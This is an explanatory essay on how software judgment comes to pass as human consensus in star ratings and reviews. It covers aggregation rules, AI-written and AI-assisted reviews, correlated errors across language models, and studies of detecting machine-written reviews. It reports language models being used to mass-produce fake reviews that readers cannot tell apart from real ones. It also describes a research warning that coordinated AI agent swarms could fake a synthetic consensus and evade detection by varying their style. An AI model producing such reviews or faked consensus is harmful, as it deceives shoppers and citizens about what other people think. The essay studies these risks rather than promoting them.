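# How machine judgment comes to look like human consensus in ratings and reviews

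## What a star rating claims to report, and where software enters

A star rating is a score, usually from one to five, that a shop, app or review site displays next to a product or business to sum up what customers thought of it. It normally appears with a count of ratings and a set of written reviews. People read all of this as social proof, which means they take other people's choices or opinions as evidence of what is good or true. The psychologist Robert Cialdini popularized the term in a 1984 book on persuasion. People also rely on social proof offline, for example when they pass an empty restaurant and go into the full one next door.

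Online shoppers have particular reasons to rely on star ratings. They cannot handle a product before buying it, the seller knows far more about it than they do, and a search returns thousands of alternatives. Osborne (2026), in *Five Stars Only*, a report for the Canadian Anti-Monopoly Project, describes reviews as a remedy for this problem and cites surveys in which reviews strongly influence the decisions of about 70% of consumers. A larger share, 90%, use reviews at all, according to *Fake and misleading reviews*, a March 2026 notice from the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces British consumer law. Amazon counted nearly 1.5 billion reviews and ratings from 125 million customers in 2022.

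*Online consumer reviews* (2018), a voluntary standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) that was confirmed in 2024, defines a rating as a value that a consumer gives to a product or service. The site then calculates an overall rating, a score that "combines all of the individual ratings given by review authors". The standard also requires a site to reflect the opinions of legitimate authors who have acquired the product. A reader who trusts the score therefore trusts that the reviewers exist and used the product, that the opinions are their own, and that the score combines those opinions.

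This does not rule out software. ISO's definition of moderation covers filtering "automatically or by human means", and something has to compute the score. Machine judgment, meaning an evaluation, weighting, selection or wording that software decides, becomes a problem when readers credit it to people. Readers can easily make this mistake with reviews because reviews have a democratic reputation. West (2021), in *Review Pollution*, calls reviews emblematic of a digital environment that has supposedly moved power from marketers to "regular people", but argues that they still do promotional work for brands.

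### The path of one rating

Suppose a person buys a kettle, uses it for a month and gives it four stars. The process that connects their experience to the next shopper's decision has six stages: the experience itself, writing the review, moderation, aggregation, ranking or summary, and reading.

Whether a buyer's experience becomes a rating depends partly on whom the shop asks and when, and a program can choose both. Amazon prompts customers for feedback in its app. A prompt sent the day after delivery reaches people who like the look of their new kettle, while one sent after six months also reaches people whose kettle lid has since broken. The CMA's *Fake reviews* (2025), guidance for businesses, lists arbitrarily stopping and starting invitations among the ways traders keep customers from writing negative reviews.

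To write a review, the buyer picks a number of stars and perhaps adds some words. Since 2019 Amazon has accepted the stars alone from customers who bought the item there. A language model can do any share of this work, such as correcting the spelling, turning three notes into a paragraph, or proposing the number of stars. A review is AI-assisted if a language model drafted or reworded the text and a person with a real experience posted it. A review is synthetic if a language model wrote it with no customer experience behind it.

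Moderation determines which reviews a site publishes. Amazon uses machine-learning models that analyse thousands of data points, including an account's links to other accounts, sign-in activity and review history, and also employs human investigators. When a genuine review is wrongly rejected, readers can't tell that it is missing. In March 2026 the CMA announced five investigations, including one into whether a number of one-star reviews moderated by the review company Feefo were never published on the car marketplace Autotrader or counted in its star ratings. The CMA had reached no conclusion when it announced the case.

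Aggregation is the rule that turns many individual ratings into one displayed score. Amazon, the largest shopping site, does not use a simple average. GeekWire reported in 2015 that Amazon had introduced a machine-learned model that considered a review's age, other customers' "helpful" votes and whether the reviewer had bought the product. Amazon still says its stars come from "advanced models" that give more weight to newer reviews and to verified purchases, a label showing that the reviewer's account bought the item on Amazon. It leaves an unverified rating out of the score until the customer adds text, an image or a video.

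Software can also decide which ratings belong together. Amazon shows reviews from one country on product pages in another if the product is the same, so a person or a program must judge whether the products match. The CMA uses the term "catalogue abuse" for presenting reviews of one product as if they were about another, which can raise the second product's score and review count.

Few shoppers will read two hundred reviews of a kettle, so what they see depends heavily on ranking, the rule that decides which products or reviews appear first. Amazon describes its "Top reviews" in social terms, as what others found most helpful. GeekWire reports that machine-learned factors similar to those behind the stars determine the order. A newer feature, the AI review summary, lets shoppers skip the reviews altogether. It is a short account of what reviewers say, generated by a language model, and Amazon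 began testing it on product pages in 2023.

Readers now encounter software as well. Amazon offers AI-powered audio about products, shopping guides on more than 100 product types, and Rufus, an assistant that answers questions. A shopper who asks whether the kettle is noisy can get a reply without opening a review, and cannot tell whether the buyer's four stars helped shape it.

### Laundering, and three forms of it

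Laundering means presenting machine judgment so that readers take it for the opinion of many people. In philosophy, *Agency Laundering and Information Technologies* (Rubel, Castro and Pham) uses "agency laundering" to describe how people obscure their own moral responsibility by handing a decision to a technology. With ratings the reverse happens, and a technology's output is attributed to people. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) uses the related term "humanwashing" for loose talk of a "human in the loop" that makes AI decision systems look as good as possible.

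In the crudest form, software makes up both the reviewer's name and the opinion, and there is no customer, or none who used the product. The CMA's guidance defines a fake review as one that "purports to be, but is not, based on a person's genuine experience", and one of its examples is buying reviews that appear to be written by individual consumers but come from bots. One operator can produce a hundred of these, and a reader will take them for the opinions of a hundred customers.

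With borrowed judgment, the reviewer is a real customer. The kettle's owner types "works fine, bit slow" into a chatbot, gets back a paragraph about elegant design and dependable performance, and posts it with five stars to match. This is laundering because the evaluation, or the choice of what to praise, comes from the model. Correcting the owner's spelling would not count, because the verdict would still be the owner's. The boundary is blurry, and a legal test of genuine experience does not settle it, since the owner did use the kettle but the review no longer reports what the owner thought.

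In reworked opinion, real people write what they think, and a platform's algorithm then changes the overall impression their reviews give by weighting some, omitting others, choosing which to show, or paraphrasing them all. The reviews themselves are neither false nor borrowed, so a skeptical shopper who checks them one by one will find nothing wrong.

One score can involve all three. In this made-up example, a kettle displays 4.6 stars from 200 ratings, and the score came about as follows.

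| What happens | Ratings | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 160 buyers each form their own verdict | 160 | 4.0 |
| 32 of them accept a chatbot's proposal of one star more | 160 | 4.2 |
| 40 accounts run by software add five stars each | 200 | 4.36 |
| The platform counts each of the newer 100 ratings three times as heavily as each of the older 100 | 200 | 4.6 |

In the last step, if the newer hundred ratings average 4.84 and the older hundred 3.88, the weighted score is (3 × 4.84 + 3.88) / 4 = 4.6. The steps can also compound. If the forty invented ratings all fall in the newer half, a rule that favors recent ratings triples their weight relative to the older ones, even though its designers never had invented ratings in mind. A different kettle, whose 200 buyers gave ratings that averaged 4.6 without any of these steps, would look the same on the page.

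The weighting in the last row may be good policy. Amazon says it favors newer reviews because products improve or decline over time. If the manufacturer had fixed a faulty lid in the spring, recent ratings would be a better guide to the kettles now on sale. The weighted rating would still poorly represent what the 160 buyers thought. Laundering concerns how accurately a rating reports buyers' opinions, which is separate from how accurately it describes the product.

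### Open and disguised machine judgment

Shoppers see plenty of machine judgment that is not passed off as human opinion. Machine judgment is open when readers can tell, where they see it, that software produced it, and disguised when its form or wording leads them to attribute it to other people.

Until April 2017, Netflix put stars next to its films and series to show how it predicted each viewer would rate them, based on that person's viewing history and past ratings. Many members thought the stars showed the average of everybody's votes. Netflix attributed the confusion to shopping and review apps, where people had grown used to stars that show an average. It replaced the stars with a "% Match" score, which it said came from its algorithms alone and was "not a measure of overall popularity". Both scores were machine judgments, but the "% Match" label gives viewers little reason to think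 the score reflects other people's votes.

Spam filtering does not count as laundering either, provided that it leaves the reported opinion intact. This means the genuine reviews that get through should show the same spread of verdicts as all the genuine reviews customers submitted. BSI's *Building trust in online consumer reviews*, a summary of the ISO standard by Britain's national standards body, lists rules that serve this end. Moderation may be automated or manual, but positive and negative reviews must go through the same process within the same time limits. Only the author may edit a review. The site must mark reviews that it has altered, for instance by translation, and must explain how it calculates overall ratings. A filter that deletes advertisements and gibberish meets the condition, but one that mistakes genuine negative reviews for fakes more often than it does genuine positive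 ones pushes the score upward.

Much of what platforms display is partly open and partly disguised. Digital Trends reproduced an early Amazon summary for an air purifier, which said that "many customers have praised its ability to clear the air" and ended with the label "AI-generated from the text of customer reviews". The label discloses that a machine wrote the summary, but leaves unclear which complaints the model left out and whether "many" could mean a dozen people or a thousand. The star score is harder to classify. Amazon discloses that it uses machine-learned models and names some of the factors, but only on help and advice pages and without the weights. When a seller complained in an Amazon forum about "some hidden qualifier or formulas", a moderator answered by quoting the help page. If sellers need that explanation, shoppers can hardly be expected to know it. They see a row of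 stars and a count, the same signs that Netflix's members read as an average.

The definition of laundering doesn't mention intent because that misreading could arise without anyone at Netflix trying to deceive. The kettle owner who posts a chatbot's paragraph wants to save five minutes, and the engineer who gives recent ratings more weight wants an up-to-date score, but either can leave shoppers with a false belief about what other customers think. ISO likewise acknowledges that problems with reviews may be intentional or unintentional. The CMA considers it misleading for a trader to remove fake reviews without promptly updating the star rating, which may happen through neglect alone.

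Motive matters a great deal for blame and penalties, but much less to a shopper deciding how far to trust a kettle's 4.6-star rating. The rating's value as evidence depends on how many people judged the kettle and how independent their judgments were. Judgments are independent if, given the kettle's true quality, knowing one reviewer's error doesn't help predict another's. A single program's verdict posted under a hundred names counts as at most one judgment, regardless of who arranged it or why.

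## Why agreement among people is evidence, and when it stops being so

Other people's opinions are useful evidence because people make different mistakes. One buyer gets the only faulty kettle in a batch, and another gives five stars to everything. If such errors are unrelated, they largely cancel out in a big group, and the overall rating mostly reflects the kettle's quality. The French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet expressed this idea mathematically in 1785, and his jury theorem remains the usual starting point for explaining when crowds get things right.

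### Condorcet's jury theorem

The theorem applies to a group that votes between two options, exactly one of which is correct, such as buyers who each judge a kettle good or bad. The competence condition requires every voter to have the same probability of being right, above one half. The independence condition requires, as it does for reviewers, that one voter's error not help predict another's. If both conditions hold, the probability that the majority is right rises as the group grows and approaches 1.

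The votes then behave like tosses of a coin weighted towards the truth. If each voter is right 70% of the time, the majority of three voters is right 78% of the time, and the majority of eleven is right 92% of the time. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, calculate that the majority of 100,000 voters would be wrong about once in eight billion decisions, even if each voter were right only 51% of the time.

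Star ratings are closer to estimates than to votes, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) gives a jury theorem for estimates. The average of many estimates converges on the true value if the estimates are independent, follow the same distribution and are correct on average. The last requirement is hard to meet. If every buyer adds half a star out of politeness, a million ratings will produce a very precise score that is half a star too high.

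Dietrich and Spiekermann take the conclusion that crowds are nearly infallible as a sign that something is wrong with Condorcet's independence condition. People usually worry that voters influence each other, but independence can also fail among people who never communicate. In their example, a government asks a group of economists in late 2007 whether a recession is coming, and prevents them from talking to each other. If the economists all read the same misleading bank balance sheets or rely on the same mistaken theory, they will tend to be wrong together. Weather that gives them all a headache would also link their errors.

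Errors with shared causes become independent if one holds those causes fixed, for example by considering only the cases in which the balance sheets were misleading. But in those cases most economists are probably wrong, so the competence condition fails. Dietrich and Spiekermann therefore replace it with a weaker one, that circumstances make voters better than chance by a given margin more often than they make them worse than chance by the same margin. Larger groups then still do better than smaller ones, but their accuracy levels off below certainty. As the group grows, the probability that the majority is right approaches the probability that the shared circumstances point towards the truth, plus half the probability that they point neither way.

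Suppose a shop collects all its kettle reviews in the first week after delivery. For 90% of kettle models, the first week is a fair guide, and each buyer judges correctly with probability 0.7. The other 10% have hinges that break after six months, and each buyer judges correctly with probability 0.3. A single buyer is then right 66% of the time, while the majority of a very large crowd is right 90% of the time. Another ten thousand first-week reviews would not raise that figure, because none of the buyers has had the kettle long enough for the hinge to break.

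### Ten approvals, and what they are worth

A shopper can use Bayes' rule to work out how far a set of reviews should change their mind. The shopper starts with some odds that the product is good. Each review multiplies those odds by a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of that review if the product is good divided by its probability if the product is bad.

Suppose reviewers approve a good product with probability 0.7 and a bad one with probability 0.4. Each approval multiplies the odds that the product is good by 0.7 / 0.4 = 1.75, and ten independent approvals multiply them by 1.75 to the tenth power, about 269. If six of the ten approvals repeat the verdict of one language model, which is as reliable as one reviewer, there are only five independent judgments and the factor falls to about 16. If the six instead come from a program that would have approved the product whatever its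 quality, they add no evidence (a likelihood ratio of 1), and the other four approvals give a factor of about 9.

The last column below applies these factors for a skeptical shopper who starts out thinking that only one such product in ten is good.

| Source of the ten approvals | Factor | Probability that the product is good |
|---|---|---|
| Ten independent reviewers | 269 | 97% |
| Four independent reviewers, six copies of one verdict | 16 | 65% |
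| Four independent reviewers, six approvals that would appear anyway | 9 | 51% |

The three pages would look identical. Copies can also override genuine complaints. A disapproval multiplies the odds by 0.3 / 0.6, so it halves them. A shopper who mistakes the six copies for six people multiplies the odds by 29, enough to outweigh four real buyers who disliked the product.

Many cases will fall between full copying and full independence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a classical model of dependent voters in which everyone copies an "opinion leader" with some probability. Suppose the leader is a chatbot as reliable as one reviewer, and each of the six reviewers adopts its verdict half the time and otherwise judges from experience. Their six approvals then multiply the odds by about 5.6, roughly as much as approvals from three independent reviewers would. Accepting a chatbot's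 verdict half the time can therefore remove half the evidence, even though all six reviews were written by real customers who own the kettle.

### The effective number of reviewers

With thousands of ratings nobody can trace who copied whom, but an average correlation can summarize the dependence. Let r be the average correlation between two reviewers' errors, measured after allowing for the product's true quality. (Good kettles get high ratings from almost everyone, and that kind of agreement is not shared error.) The average of n equally variable ratings then has a variance of (1 + (n − 1)r) / n times that of a single rating. For m independent reviewers the figure is 1 / m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of reviewers:

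m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

All n reviewers count when the correlation r is 0, and they count as one person when r is 1. In a large group, even a small correlation greatly reduces the effective number of reviewers. With r = 0.05, which would be hard to notice in any two reviewers, 1,000 reviewers count as 1,000 / 50.95, or about 20. Adding 9,000 more barely changes the result, because the effective number can never exceed 1 / r. Scores based on 1,000 and 10,000 ratings are therefore both about as informative as 20 independent opinions, even though the second looks far more reliable.

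The formula gives only 2.5 effective reviewers for the ten approvals with six copies, although the page contains five separate judgments. The figures differ because a plain average gives the copied verdict six of the ten votes. Someone who knew which reviews were copies could count them once and get the full value of five reviewers, but a shopper who sees only the average cannot.

The formula measures how steady an average is, which is not quite the same as how often a majority is right. *Odds Law* (2026), a mathematical paper on how groups of fallible problem-solvers can become reliable, includes a theorem about the majority's accuracy. If shared influences only add noise and never make voters worse than chance, the majority still converges on the truth as the group grows, but more slowly. If they sometimes make voters worse than chance, the error rate of a very large majority settles at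 the probability of that happening, which is 10% in the hinge example. Correlation is therefore most harmful when a common influence can mislead most reviewers at once. Whether language models have this effect depends on how much their mistakes overlap.

### How far language models share errors

The most extreme overlap occurs when one model answers many times. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026), a paper on competition mathematics, reports that a model given the same prompt makes the same systematic mistakes whatever the random seed. At an error correlation of 0.3, eight attempts count as 2.6 independent votes. Giving each attempt a different reasoning strategy did not solve the problem. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) tested three model voters on trading signals and found an error correlation of 0.96, which made them equivalent to 1.03 independent voters. Their majority was right 59.9% of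 the time, compared with 64.9% for independent voters of the same individual accuracy.

Models from different companies can still make the same mistakes, so combining them may not make their judgments independent. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared pairs of models on multiple-choice questions that both had got wrong, since two good models will agree on right answers. Among 71 models tested on 14,042 questions, pairs chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the wrong answers. Among 349 models tested on 12,032 questions, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Models from the same company agreed more, but so did more accurate models, even when they had different makers and designs.

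Kim and colleagues also ran a test that is closer to reviewing, in which twenty models rated how well a résumé fit a job description for 1,800 pairings, with no answer key. The researchers rated 450 of the pairings themselves and compared how far the models departed from their ratings. For two models of average accuracy from different companies, these departures had a correlation of about 0.65. Taken at face value, this means that any number of such raters would provide no more evidence than about 1.5 independent ones. But some of the correlation probably comes from the human ratings, since a quirk in them shows up as the same "error" in every model.

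*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the effective-number formula to nine models from seven developers. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The majority view of 100 human annotators served as the right answer for each of 1,000 sentence pairs. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.39, so the nine counted as 2.2 independent judges, and adding more models with the same correlation could not have raised that number above 2.6. Two other datasets gave 2.4 and 2.5. All nine models agreed on 319 of the 1,000 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those. If their errors had been independent, they would have been wrong on about 0.02%.

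Kohli checked whether the models made the same errors because some items were hard, but difficulty explained only about 7% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, or 13.5% with a finer measure of difficulty. People share errors as well. By Kohli's estimate, ten human annotators would count as 4.0 to 5.8 independent ones, roughly twice the figure for the models. This comparison is rough because it treats annotators as interchangeable, and it may overstate people's independence because a human majority defined the right answer. Still, a crowd of real customers also provides much less independent evidence than its size suggests.

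Even where models differ, mixing them may help little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, asked how often two models both accept the same false claim. If the models wrongly accept false claims with probabilities p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the answer is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

If one model accepts 10% of false claims, another accepts 5%, and their errors are independent, both would accept 0.5% of false claims. If the less accurate model also made every error the other made, both would accept 5%. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 openly available models from five families on five datasets and estimated each model's judgments from its internal activations. Pairing models from different families lowered the average correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from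 9.8% to 8.9%. With another way of reading the activations, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The models' own error rates mattered more than their family.

More accurate models have been found to have more correlated errors. As models improve, they may make fewer mistakes but share a larger fraction of them. Someone who relies on one good model still benefits, but polling many models to catch the remaining mistakes helps little. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but models that answered wrongly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, so they often outvoted the models that were right. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026), which fitted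 a statistical model to the votes of 28 language models on four tasks, concludes that positive dependence between models' errors leaves some error even in very large committees.

Evidence on shared wording and ideas is more contested. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests and collected 50 responses per model to each. They compared the responses using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Texts with similar meanings have a similarity score close to 1. When one model answered the same request repeatedly, its responses had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. When asked for a short product description of an iPhone case, models from two companies both used phrases such as "with bold, eye-catching".

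In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argue that these scores are high partly because all the responses answer the same request. When they paired responses that answered the same request with different ideas, 20% to 32% of the pairs still scored above 0.8. Pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. But Jiang and colleagues did not measure how similar people's answers to the same requests are, and without that comparison nobody can tell how unusual the models are. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that changing the prompt alone made responses more varied.

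That last result matters for reviews, because anyone who generates them can ask for variety too. Different wording doesn't make the verdicts independent, since a hundred differently worded texts praising a kettle can all depend on one instruction to praise it. The studies of shared errors are therefore more relevant to a rating's value than those of shared style. However, none of them tested product reviews, and they mostly used questions that a model could answer from the text it was given. A model reviewing a kettle has only the listing, the prompt and its training data to go on. Two models given the same listing have even more in common than the economists with their bank balance sheets.

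### When a consensus indicates knowledge

Correlations can show that people agree too often for their judgments to be independent, but they don't explain why people agree. Philosophers of science have studied this question because the public often has to rely on scientific consensus without being able to check the science. In *When is consensus knowledge based?*, the philosopher Boaz Miller argues that people may infer that a consensus rests on knowledge when knowledge is the best explanation of it. The main rival explanations are luck, shared bias or misleading evidence, and agreement for reasons unrelated to truth.

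Miller's example of agreement for reasons unrelated to truth is a 1956 report on radiation by the US National Academy of Sciences. The geneticists who drafted it disagreed considerably about safe doses, but they publicly presented a consensus because they worried that physicists would otherwise claim authority over the subject and thought the public would cope badly with uncertainty. That consensus would have formed whether or not it was true. Similarly, the six approvals have a likelihood ratio of 1 because they appear whatever the product's quality.

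According to Miller, knowledge is the best explanation for agreement when three conditions hold together, each of which is a matter of degree. The parties must share standards of evidence and basic concepts, so that they are agreeing about the same thing. Their view must rest on varied lines of evidence that appear to support each other. And the group must be socially diverse, which makes shared bias a less likely explanation.

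These conditions don't transfer directly to a review page. By consensus Miller means a position that members of a community jointly accept, whereas reviewers post separately and never settle on a common view. The conditions still help in judging what best explains a row of five-star reviews. Human reviewers often apply different standards, since four stars may mean "excellent" to one buyer and "slightly disappointing" to another. But their evidence can be varied if one has hard water, another makes tea ten times a day and a third has weak wrists. Reviews written by a single model may apply consistent standards and describe a convincing range of households, while containing no evidence from any of them.

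Vickers (2022), in *What is future-proof science?*, proposes that a scientific claim is safe from being overturned if at least 95% of a large, international and diverse scientific community would call it a scientific fact. Vickers argues that no claim that met this standard has ever been overturned. People who apply the test consider only who agrees and do not examine the scientific evidence themselves. Shoppers do much the same when they trust a star rating without inspecting the product. But a program can produce near-unanimous approval in minutes, so the value of that approval as evidence depends mostly on whether it comes from a large and diverse community, and a star rating reveals very little about that. Product reviews also have no comparable historical record showing that near-unanimity is reliable.

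### Is a good verdict still good evidence when copied?

Machine judgment does not always make ratings less informative. If a model approves 95% of good products and only 10% of bad ones, its approval multiplies the odds that a product is good by 9.5, slightly more than four approvals from the human reviewers in the earlier example. A model with access to repair records might also be more accurate than a huge crowd of first-week buyers, because it would have data on the hinge. A shopper may therefore do better with one good judge than with many mediocre ones. Kohli's results partly support this, since the best single model matched or outperformed the panel of nine on all three datasets.

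If a hundred accounts post this model's approval, the skeptical shopper who started at 10% should still multiply the odds by only 9.5 and end at about 51%. A shopper who takes them for a hundred independent buyers would multiply the odds by 1.75 to the hundredth power, a number with 25 digits, and would be practically certain. The model will also approve one bad product in ten, and then all hundred reviews will be wrong, with no dissenting review to alert anyone. The same approval would be useful evidence if it were labeled as one model's verdict, because shoppers could then weigh it properly.

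A review copied from a chatbot's draft can still add evidence, and how much it adds depends on how readily its author would have overruled the draft. A buyer who would refuse to post the draft's praise for a leaking kettle has tested it against experience. If such buyers let an approving draft stand for 95% of good products and 60% of bad ones, each posted approval multiplies the odds that the product is good by about 1.6, nearly as much as an unaided review. Buyers who would post the draft whether the product was good or bad add nothing.

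Ratings also partly reflect taste. Jury theorems require an answer that is correct independently of the vote, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that judgments of taste may have none. Whether a kettle is pretty, for example, is not a fact in the same sense as whether it leaks. On matters of taste, people look at ratings to learn how many others like something and how much they disagree. A hundred copies of a model's opinion cannot supply that information, however capable the model is, because they replace people's varied preferences with a single opinion.

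### Coordinated agents and the independence of real people

The copies discussed so far have been passive, but software can also organize them. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025) warn about groups of AI agents that keep persistent identities, pursue a common goal while varying their tone and content, and adapt to people's reactions. Such agents could create a "synthetic consensus" by making a view look widely held among apparently independent voices. The researchers argue that citizens may overestimate how much information this agreement contains, and that coordinated output can erode the independence and diversity on which the wisdom of crowds depends. They expect the effect to be strongest where platforms amplify social proof.

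They write about politics and present these harms as conditional projections. They also cite evidence that such campaigns may not work well. Exposure to the Russian campaign on Twitter in 2016 was highly concentrated, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. But the argument about independence also applies to shops, and part of it doesn't depend on malice. Older detection methods look for accounts that behave too similarly to be independent, and agents that vary their style and timing can evade these methods even though their judgments are no more independent.

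Invented opinions can also make genuine ones less useful as evidence. Schroeder and colleagues point out that people may themselves spread an artificial consensus, and reviewers who adjust to the ratings they have already seen would do so without noticing. The invented reviews then become a shared source of error among real customers. If this raised the average correlation between those customers' errors from 0.05 to 0.10, their reviews, however many there were, could provide at most as much evidence as 10 independent reviews, down from 20. Deleting the invented reviews afterwards would not undo the change.

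## Reviews written by machines: how common they are and whether anyone can tell

Shoppers could adjust for machine-written reviews if they could recognize them, or at least knew how common they were. A review is machine-written if most of its wording comes from a language model. It may be synthetic, with no customer experience behind it, or AI-assisted, and outsiders usually have only the text to judge by. Researchers have tested whether people or software can recognize such text, and have tried to estimate what share of all reviews is machine-written even though recognition is imperfect.

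### What language models changed

Software could write convincing reviews well before ChatGPT. Fortune (2017) reported that researchers at the University of Chicago had trained a neural network on real reviews, and that its restaurant reviews were "effectively indistinguishable" from those of real diners. Few fraudsters could have built such a system, but language models later let anyone generate convincing reviews by typing a request.

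Machine-written reviews also became very cheap. Gambetti and Han (2023), in *Combat AI With AI*, noted that they cost considerably less than fakes from human sellers, and prices have fallen steeply since. Lerman, Rigbi and Dover (2026), in *The Role of AI in Online Reviews*, report that OpenAI charged $0.03 per thousand tokens of output for GPT-4 Turbo in November 2023 and $0.0006 for GPT-4o mini in July 2024. A token averages about three-quarters of a word. Reviews on Trustpilot, a site where customers rate businesses, average 33 words, so generating a million of them would have cost about $1,300 at the first price and $27 at the second, not counting the prompts.

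Low prices make large volumes practical. In 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission sued the company behind Rytr, an AI writing tool. The agency said some subscribers had produced hundreds and perhaps thousands of reviews for garage-door repair companies and other businesses, according to ABC News' *The internet is rife with fake reviews. Will AI make it worse?* Models can also vary the wording, so filters can no longer rely on finding the same paragraph posted under many names. Fraudsters still need accounts to post the reviews, and they need to make a purchase to get a verified-purchase label.

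Lerman and colleagues looked for signs that better and cheaper models had affected Trustpilot. Using 13.8 million reviews from 2023 and 2024, they compared the week before with the week after ten dates on which OpenAI released a model or cut a price. Verified reviews, which Trustpilot links to a confirmed transaction or experience, served as the control group because they are harder for fraudsters to produce. Relative to verified reviews, unverified reviews became slightly more negative, with the share of one-star ratings rising by 0.34 percentage points and the share of five-star ratings falling by 0.46 points. The effect came from new models rather than price cuts, perhaps because generating text was already so cheap.

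The researchers suggest that businesses used the models to attack competitors, but add that Trustpilot may simply be better at removing fake praise. Their evidence is indirect because they could observe ratings and dates but not who or what wrote each review. They expected AI use to make reviews more alike, but found no significant change in similarity. A better model might also have helped genuinely unhappy customers write complaints. The method captures only the change around each date, so it cannot show what share of Trustpilot's reviews machines wrote.

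### Whether readers can tell

In *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'*, Meng, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked 288 UK adults to sort 50 reviews of home and kitchen products into real and fake. Half came from a public collection of Amazon reviews. OpenAI's o1 model wrote the other half from product information, with instructions to imitate ordinary customers. Participants saw the product's details next to each review and imagined that they worked in quality assurance at Amazon.

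Participants were right 50.8% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. They recognized 65.8% of the real reviews but only 35.8% of the generated ones, so they called about a third of each kind fake. A verdict of "fake" therefore had a likelihood ratio of 0.358 / 0.342, or about 1.05, and a shopper would learn almost nothing from it. Participants' confidence averaged 67%, and the more confident ones did no better. Familiarity with language models did not help either, although younger people were slightly more accurate.

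Participants were more suspicious of positive reviews. As star ratings rose, they more often mistook real reviews for fakes (a correlation of −0.72 between rating and accuracy) and more often caught generated ones (a correlation of 0.75). This left them worst at spotting fake negative reviews. Shoppers who have learned to discount five-star reviews may still believe an invented complaint.

Meng and colleagues then gave the same reviews to seven chat models that ranked among the best in March 2025. Each model judged every review three times, and accuracy ranged from 35.6% to 50%. The models caught only 9% of the generated reviews, because most models called nearly everything real. Grok-3 never called a review fake. All seven models are now old, and the researchers used a single standard prompt without training any model for the task. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well purpose-built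 detectors or the best current models would do.

The human result has limits too. It comes from fifty reviews in one product category, and one model wrote all the fakes. The "real" reviews came from Amazon, so some could have been human-written fakes. Actual shoppers can also look at a reviewer's other posts.

Still, an earlier study of restaurant reviews, *The Turing test of online reviews* (Kovács, 2024), had very similar results in two experiments with 301 people in total. In the first, Yale Alumni Magazine reports, participants judged whether reviews were written by a person or a machine, from a mix of 100 human reviews from 2019 and 100 that GPT-4 Turbo had written about the same restaurants. They were right about half the time. Even when Kovács paid people for accuracy, they often mistook human reviews for machine-written ones and machine-written reviews for human ones.

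People may do a little better with published reviews. Knight, Bart and Yang (2025), in *Generative AI and the Perceived Quality of User-Generated Content*, showed participants 50 published reviews, half of which a detector had flagged as involving AI. Participants' suspicions matched the flags more often than chance, but the relationship was modest. One possible reason people do better with these reviews is that ordinary users seldom ask a model to hide its usual style, whereas the researchers in the other two studies did.

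### What trained detectors can do

Developers train a detector on many texts labeled "human" or "machine" to recognize statistical differences in wording. The detector scores each new text, and the user chooses a threshold above which a text counts as machine-written. A lower threshold raises both the detector's sensitivity, which is the share of machine-written texts it catches, and its false-positive rate, which is the share of human-written texts it wrongly flags.

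Schäfer, Mofreh and Steinebach (2026), in *Ghostwriters of the Marketplace*, built a large dataset for training detectors of machine-written reviews. Six language models wrote 78,724 reviews of businesses and services in a wide range of tones, and the human examples were Google reviews posted before 2018. The researchers used the dataset to train a detector based on RoBERTa, a small language model from 2019. On reviews held back from training, the detector had an F1 score of 99.98%. An F1 score is high only if a detector finds most of the machine-written texts and rarely flags human ones.

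On other kinds of text from RAID, a standard test collection, the score fell to 41% for film reviews, 36% for news articles and 30% for Reddit posts. In the reverse test, a detector that Schäfer and colleagues trained on news articles flagged every Google review as machine-written, including the human ones.

The change of subject explains only part of the drop. RAID contains a lot of text from older models, and the review detector caught every film review by ChatGPT and GPT-4 but missed most of those by GPT-2. It also scored between 99.4% and 100% on reviews of businesses and health apps by three models not used in its training. Scores were slightly lower for texts under 100 words, a drawback because most consumer reviews are short. The three models had also received prompts similar to those given to the original six, so the detector may partly have learned to recognize the effects of those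 prompts.

Commercial detectors have done well in independent tests. In *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, Jabarian and Imas (2025) tested three of them on 1,992 human passages from before 2020, including 200 Amazon reviews and 100 restaurant reviews, and on matching texts by GPT-4.1, Claude Opus 4 and two other models. They calculated how often the detector gave a random machine-written text a higher score than a random human one. For reviews, the lowest result was 99.8% for Pangram, 98.4% for Originality.ai and 96% for GPTZero. An open-source detector based on RoBERTa got 56% to 78%. Its makers had trained it on text from GPT-2, so its weak results were probably due more to old training examples than to RoBERTa itself.

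The detectors differed more on machine text that had been run through software to make it look human. GPTZero missed about half of it or more in most cases, while Pangram's miss rate stayed low, according to a research brief on the study from the University of Chicago's Becker Friedman Institute (BFI, 2025).

*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) tested Pangram and GPTZero on 200 human texts and 200 texts by recently released frontier models, and both detectors classified all 400 correctly. However, none of the machine-written texts was a review. Even a detector that wrongly flagged 1.5% of human texts would have about a one-in-twenty chance of making no mistakes on 200 of them. If only a few percent of reviews are machine-written, an error rate that small can still badly distort an estimate of how common they are.

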